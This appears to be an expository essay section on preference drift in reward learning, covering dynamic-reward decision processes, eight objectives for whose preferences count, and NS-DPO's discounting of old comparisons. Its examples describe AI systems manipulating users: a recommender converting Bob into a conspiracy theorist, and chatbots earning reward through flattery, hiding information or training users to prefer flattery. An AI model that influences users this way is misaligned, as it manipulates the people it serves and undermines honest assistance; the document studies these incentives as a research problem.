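Suppose 73% of raters prefer the chatbot's flattering answer to its plain one at the start of a run, and only 27% do at the end. In the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering answer's lead in reward changes from about 1 to about −1. Perhaps the raters always wanted frank answers but didn't notice the flattery until the developers gave them better instructions. In that case, the goal stayed the same, the proxy improved, and the early comparisons were mistakes. Or perhaps the raters enjoyed flattery at first and grew tired of it. In that case, the goal changed, and the early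 comparisons were right at the time.

The retrained reward model is the same in both cases. If the shares had moved the other way, from 27% to 73%, the raters might have come to like flattery, or they might have become careless. Developers should trust the newer comparisons if the raters came to like flattery, and the older ones if they became careless.

Theorists have formalised both readings. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes one ideal set of preferences and treats any departure from it as imperfect feedback, with a budget that caps the total departure. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the true reward change over time. Any sequence of choices that fits the second model also fits the first if the budget is large enough, and the budget can't be inferred from the choices.

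Asking people why they changed their minds can help show whether their preferences changed or only their beliefs. Someone who stops liking a medical answer after learning that it is false still prefers true answers. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that reward learning mixes preferences with beliefs, moods and biases, and may, for example, infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. They doubt that anyone can fully separate these factors in practice, and deciding which of them should count is partly a moral judgement.

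### Dynamic-reward decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) by adding a set Θ of possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how they judge the system's actions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The probability of the next situation is

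T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Because θ′ depends on a, the system can change the person as well as the world. When the data depend on the model, the earlier theory asks whether retraining settles down. A DR-MDP raises the further question of whose judgement should decide if the result is good.

In one of their examples, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

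| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous. Over ten steps, starting from Bob's original views, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

| Preferences that judge the ten steps | Never show | Always show |
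| --- | --- | --- |
| Those Bob has at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Those he had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him lowers the score by 110 in the first step and raises it by 90 in every later one. Converting him therefore increases the total score if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

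Changing the scores to defend that objective could start a contest that the model has no rule for ending. A defender could argue that the scores are wrong because, if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. But the converted Bob could inflate his own scores in the same way.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count:

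| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Does it reward influence? | Acceptable change it can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's current ones | Yes, if the new preferences give higher scores | Change that makes the person harder to please |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Yes, and earlier objections count for nothing | Change that makes the person harder to please |
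| Initial reward | Those at the start | Sometimes | Change that the starting preferences oppose |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had without the system | Sometimes | Improvement beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter how they develop | No | Any change the system would cause |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Sometimes, if influence pays at once | Change that takes time to pay off |
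| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Sometimes | Change that the chosen set opposes |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Only if every set rates the policy at least as highly as inaction | Change that any one set opposes |

ParetoUD considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in its name), meaning they are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences. Among these, it selects a policy for which no alternative is better under one set of preferences without being worse under another.

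Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives, at least under simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Training a reward model once and then optimising against it can resemble initial reward. RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore earn a higher reward by influencing the rater through flattery or by hiding information.

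Optimising initial reward can still give an assistant reason to change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Judged by his initial preferences, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10. Initial reward can also lock preferences in, so if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it favours keeping him one. Retraining the reward model may not help, since Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

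Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably remove the incentive either. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of processes with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. They prove that if the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it, real-time reward favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead, however much reward it loses at first. A system that looks only one step ahead may instead choose clickbait, which earns a click now and disappoints the user later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

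Real-time reward can favour influence that the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another of their examples, the person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person scores them at 25 and 20, which is 20 more in each case. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10, but influencing the person first and then doing nothing earns 25. Adding a constant for each prompt was harmless earlier because the policy couldn't choose its prompts. Here the policy can choose which constant applies, and we can't determine the constants from comparisons within each cognitive state.

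The cautious objectives keep the system from converting Bob, but they also prevent welcome influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would endorse once she felt energetic. Her scores and preference changes are the same as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves both of them alone, while under real-time reward and final reward it influences both. Justifying a system that nudges Diana but leaves Bob alone requires information that isn't in the mathematics.

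### Why a convergence guarantee cannot choose

Carroll and colleagues prove that, once developers choose a rule for scoring whole histories, they can turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary decision process with the same optimal policies. The new process stores the history in its state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the rule's score for the whole history. The objective is therefore fixed even though the person's preferences change, and convergence theorems apply to it to the same extent as to any other fixed objective.

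Convergence proofs work equally well for incompatible rules. One proof could show that training under initial reward converges to never showing Bob conspiracy theories, and another that training under real-time reward converges to always showing them. Both could be correct, because each takes its objective as a premise.

Using dynamic regret also means choosing whose preferences count. Researchers have studied it in duelling bandits, where in each of T rounds a learner picks two of K items and observes which one wins. *ANACONDA* (2022) uses it instead of static regret because one item may not stay a good benchmark while preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, bound this regret, up to logarithmic factors, by √(SKT) for S switches in preferences, or by V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for a total change of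 V_T.

The benchmark uses whatever preferences the person has in each round, however they came about. Measured against this benchmark, the system that converts Bob has a regret of 110 in the first step and none afterwards. Over a long run its average regret approaches zero, which is also the average regret of a system that never shows him conspiracy theories.

### Discounting old comparisons

If developers decide that present preferences should count, they still have to learn them from data collected over months or years. Son and colleagues do this by giving old comparisons less weight. If someone preferred answer yᵢ to answer yᵢ′ at time tᵢ, and T is the present, their loss is

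−Σ ρ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(r(yᵢ) − r(yᵢ′))

where ρ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. Their method, NS-DPO, doesn't train a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which lets it replace r(y) with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and train the policy on the comparisons directly.

Their guarantee rests on several assumptions:

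- The policy is log-linear, so each answer's logit is a weighted sum of d known features. The features and weights are bounded, and a constraint rules out different weights that describe the same policy.
- The best weights move by a total distance of at most B_T, and the developers know B_T.
- The reference policy's answers vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Every time step supplies at least a minimum number of comparisons and at most a maximum.

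With n comparisons and ρ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)), the trained policy's expected reward under present preferences falls short of the optimal policy's by at most the order of

d B_T^(1/2) n^(−1/4)

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed B_T, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods for fixed preferences, whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2), need four times as many. Because n grows in proportion to T, the bound shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than √T. Under steady drift, B_T grows like T and the bound becomes useless in a long enough record.

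Son and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic preferences that rotated from one set of weights to another over the middle third of 100 time steps. The weights moved a total distance of about 3.1, for which the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.94. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the test preferences correctly for any ρ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the choice hardly mattered. Training on only a window of recent comparisons was similarly accurate but took more steps.

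They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. When survey answers drifted from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that weighted all comparisons equally. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped. When the labels switched from one reward model to another, NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points if the switch came late and reversed most labels. Without any drift, NS-DPO did as well as the standard method.

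The researchers simulated all of this drift, and in one set of experiments they set ρ using the date of the switch, which developers would rarely know. They measured how well the models predicted preferences but did not measure whether people liked the models' answers.

### Preferences that the system has induced

Discounting gives more weight to recent preferences, whatever caused them. Suppose 27% of people preferred flattery during the first 70 time steps. A chatbot then accustomed its users to flattery, and 73% preferred it during the last 30. With equal weights, flattery wins 41% of the comparisons, so the reward model favours plain answers. With ρ = 0.95, the last 30 steps carry 79% of the weight and flattery wins 63%, so the reward model favours the flattery that the chatbot taught people to prefer.

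NS-DPO learns from data collected before training, so the policy being trained can't influence the people whose comparisons it learns from. Son and colleagues attribute preference drift to outside causes such as new information and social trends, but an earlier version of the chatbot may have shaped the comparisons. The researchers also suggest extending the method to data that arrive during training, where the policy could influence the next comparisons.

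Giving old comparisons more weight would protect people from induced preferences, but it would also hold them to views they had good reason to abandon. Developers could instead look for what caused the change. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing people's preferences with how they would have developed without the system, which earlier research has tried to estimate. If the taste for flattery grew among the chatbot's users but not among similar people who didn't use it, the chatbot is a likely cause. This comparison becomes difficult once nearly everyone uses such systems. It also can't determine whether the influence was bad, since Diana's trainer would look just as influential.

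*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should govern it responsibly instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. Developers would still need a standard for acceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one could come from letting people's reward functions score changes in their own preferences. Someone could then ask an assistant to help them learn to enjoy exercise but not to make them fond of flattery. Such wishes can change too. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some.
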